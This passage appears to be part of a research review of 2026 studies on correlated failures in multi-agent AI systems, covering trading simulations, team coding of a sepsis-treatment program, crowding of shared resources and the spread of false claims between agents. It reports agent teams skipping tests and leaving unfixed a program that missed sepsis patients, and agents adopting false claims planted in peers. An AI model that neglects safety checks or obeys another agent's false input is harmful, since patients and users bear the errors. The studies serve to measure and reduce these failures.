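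More capable pairs had higher correlations. Capability and whether the two models came from the same company together explained 48 or 58 percent of the variation in correlation between pairs, depending on the measure of capability. Sharing a company made no significant difference, so buying models from several companies may add less variety than a user expects. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be.

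If the remainders have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the average over N models is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The second term is the shared part, which does not average out. In the study, σ² is 0.021 and the second term is 0.010, so ρ is about 0.48. Averaging eight models would reduce the variance to about 0.011, compared with 0.003 if they were independent. But these are correlations between actions, and not all of the actions were mistakes. Two models that both respond sensibly to a price trend would also have correlated remainders.

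The researchers then simulated a market of random traders and AI traders, using one model at a time. With accurate information, prices stayed closer to the true value as the share of AI traders rose. When all the agents received the same false commentary, which put the true value 25 to 30 percent too low, prices moved further from the true value as that share rose. In a market with only AI traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline.

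The simulation compares the AI traders with random traders, not with the same AI agents acting separately. Every AI trader received the false commentary, so the initial failure already covered the whole group. Measuring how much trading together added would require giving the same commentary to agents in separate markets. Each market contained only one model, so the simulation also does not show whether a mixture of models would do better.

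### Teams that check less

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers. All nine team members used the same model. The study covered five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs for most combinations of model and team design.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget allowed treatment for only 14, so a program that kept to the budget could catch at most half of the cases.

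Teams usually gave less weight to safety. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the last two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four had gaps of 12 to 17 points. An operator therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from the model's capability or from its results on another task.

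Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer wrote one part, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients, or fix it if they did notice. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's average advantage across the five models from 24 points to 4.

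That estimate may be too high because another Claude model, which had access to each run's final score, judged the behaviours from transcripts. It did have to quote evidence for every judgement. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

The remedies are better evidence, because the researchers changed the team's design themselves and measured the results. These are the average gains in the sepsis task over the ordinary team:

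| Change to the team | Extra sepsis cases caught, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Manager writes a safety specification | 15 |
| One programmer is responsible for the safety of the whole system | 26 |
| Safety specification and responsible programmer | 32 |

The responsible programmer could change any file, whoever had written it. The combination was also the most reliable remedy in the news task, although one model's team remained 8 points behind the single agent. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, nor did having them review one another's work.

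The comparison with a single agent measures how much is lost by dividing the work. The experiment does not introduce an error and track its spread, so it does not test copying, nor does it test common failure, crowding or runs. The comparison still matters for r, the average number of further failures per failure, because a larger team may do less checking.

### Crowding a shared resource

The agents in those teams shared a task. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people but draw on the same resource. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios involving a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings. In each scenario, it compared a team with one agent per person to a single coordinator that served everyone.

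The teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. With a shared computing budget and 4 to 16 users, teams using Claude Opus 5 completed work worth 30 percent of the best possible total, while the coordinator achieved 64 percent. In the code queue, the teams achieved 81 percent and the coordinator 92 percent. Larger teams also had more idle members. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen.

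Paliskara and colleagues also ran teams whose agents could not message one another. Under the computing budget, removing messages reduced Opus 5's result from 30 to 7 percent. In the clinic, where 17 to 52 agents each sought an urgent appointment, removing them raised Opus 5's success rate from 69.5 to 81 percent. The clinic's agents could still read shared patient notes, which may have made messages less necessary. Links between agents, like loans between banks, can prevent failures in one setting and cause them in another.

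Even the silent teams were connected, because their agents competed for the same budget or calendar. In an unconnected group, each agent would have had its own share of the resource. The closest control was a single agent working for one user without competitors. Under the computing budget, teams of eight and sixteen also did worse than this control.

Some of the failures had simple causes. In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, which was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the final order. But that agent had the request in view when it ordered in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. The researchers reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73 percent of these reruns honoured the request, compared with 46 percent without the check.

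Different remedies helped in other settings. Under the computing budget, adding an agent to direct the others improved the results at every team size. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the 84.3 percent achieved with a coordinator.

The delay caused by crowding is easier to calculate in a simpler game. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents, all using the same small GPT model, choose between two roads every day. If n agents take a road, the trip lasts 20 + 80n/50 minutes, so an even split gives 60 minutes. If each agent flipped a coin, chance imbalances would raise the average to 60.8 minutes.

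| Daily information | Average trip, minutes |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's own past trips | 96 |
| Yesterday's times on both roads | 71 |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 |
| The same tip, with a warning that others may follow it | 95 |

After the warning, about 96 percent of the agents stayed on one road, although any of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. The average trip took 35 minutes longer than it would have with an even split, whereas choosing by coin flip would have added only 0.8 minutes. This comparison measures the effect of making similar choices but not the effect of the connection itself, because the agents share the roads in both cases.

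The result depended on the model and on how many agents received the warning. Claude and Gemini agents also shifted away from the recommended road, but they did not get stuck on the other one. Twelve groups of 20 people stayed close to an even split between the two roads. In groups of 20 GPT agents, warning five and giving the rest only yesterday's times reduced the average trip from 71 to 65 minutes, while warning all 20 raised it to 95.

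*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) separates the effect of similarity from that of average behaviour more cleanly. Groups of nine agents shared a resource that could complete eight jobs. Each agent's prompt contained a number, which was the same for all nine agents in some groups and different for each agent in others. Both conditions used the same prompts overall, so they differed only in which agents worked together.

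With a model called Sol, groups completed an average of 5.12 jobs when their members saw the same number and 7.25 when they saw different ones. With Gemini, the averages were 5.50 and 7.25. Groups with identical prompts left three to four times as many jobs unfinished, although the Sol agents chose the more popular option almost equally often in the two conditions, 160 and 158 times out of 216. Varying the prompts does not always help, because a third model, Haiku, made the same choice whatever number it saw.

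### Errors that agents copy

The most direct estimate of r comes from Niu, Shu and Zhao's *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026). They connected six copies of the model grok-4.3 in three layouts, gave one copy a false claim, and counted how many of its neighbours adopted it. They repeated this for 36 questions about fictional facts and followed the error further for 12 of them.

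| Links per agent | 2 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours that adopted the error, r | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Limit on total failures, 1/(1 − r) | 3 | None | None |
| Agents in error at the end, including the first | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

If the other five agents would have answered correctly on their own, one failure became 2 to 2.7 failures, which is close to an amplification ratio. With five links, the final number of failures is no higher than the first agent plus the agents it converted directly, because every agent had already received the claim. In a group of six, even an r above 1 can cause only limited damage.

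In every layout, a third of the neighbours adopted the error, so r rose in proportion to the number of links. Niu and colleagues prove that r does not depend on the number of recipients if each sender has a fixed amount of influence to divide among them, much as a bankrupt bank's creditors divide its shortfall. The experiment instead fits the case where a message is as persuasive to each of five readers as to each of two.

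The constant third has another possible explanation. All six agents used the same model, so a third of the questions may have misled every agent and the rest none. On that third, r would be 2, 4 or 5, and the averages in the table would hide the fact that the agents all fail on the same questions.

Removing links also has a drawback, because agents use them to compare answers. Niu and colleagues calculate that if each agent is right 65 percent of the time and errors are independent, an agent needs the opinions of 16 others for a majority vote to be right 90 percent of the time. If the agents tend to make the same mistakes, even 16 may not be enough.

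The position of the first error can matter more than the number of links. Xie and colleagues put an outdated notice about a data source into one agent's instructions. In two systems with a central coordinator, an error that started with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that started with a worker reached only 10 percent of agents in one system and 16 percent in the other. In a test of six systems, the error eventually reached every agent in five, including some with agents assigned to review the others' work.

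These figures probably overstate how easily ordinary mistakes spread, because agents are supposed to follow their instructions. When the researchers instead stated a false claim plainly in a message, it seldom reached the final output, although in one setting it did 47 percent of the time. The acceptance probabilities they fitted to their model, from 0.37 to 0.92 per link and round, probably also overstate this spread, because they describe a meaningless codeword that an agent has no reason to reject.

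An experiment that starts with a false claim and counts its copies also misses errors that arise when agents interact. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes these errors, in which an agent replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, from cases where an agent passes on an error or corrects it.

Yu and colleagues compared copying with common failure by giving the same kind of factual error either to one agent or to every agent that received the task. They tested three Qwen models in six team layouts, on questions that required combining facts from several documents. The error reduced the accuracy of the final answer by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average when one agent received it, and by 16 to 27 points when all of them did.

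Far more agents started with the error in the second case, so the difference is not evidence of amplification. The smaller figure can't be used to estimate r either, because several agents may repeat an error that the final answer leaves out.

The researchers also combined the agents' measured responses to predict which pairings of layout and error would change the final output most. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the intermediate steps. An operator could use such measurements to compare team layouts before deploying them, although the predictions were better at ranking the changes than at estimating their size.
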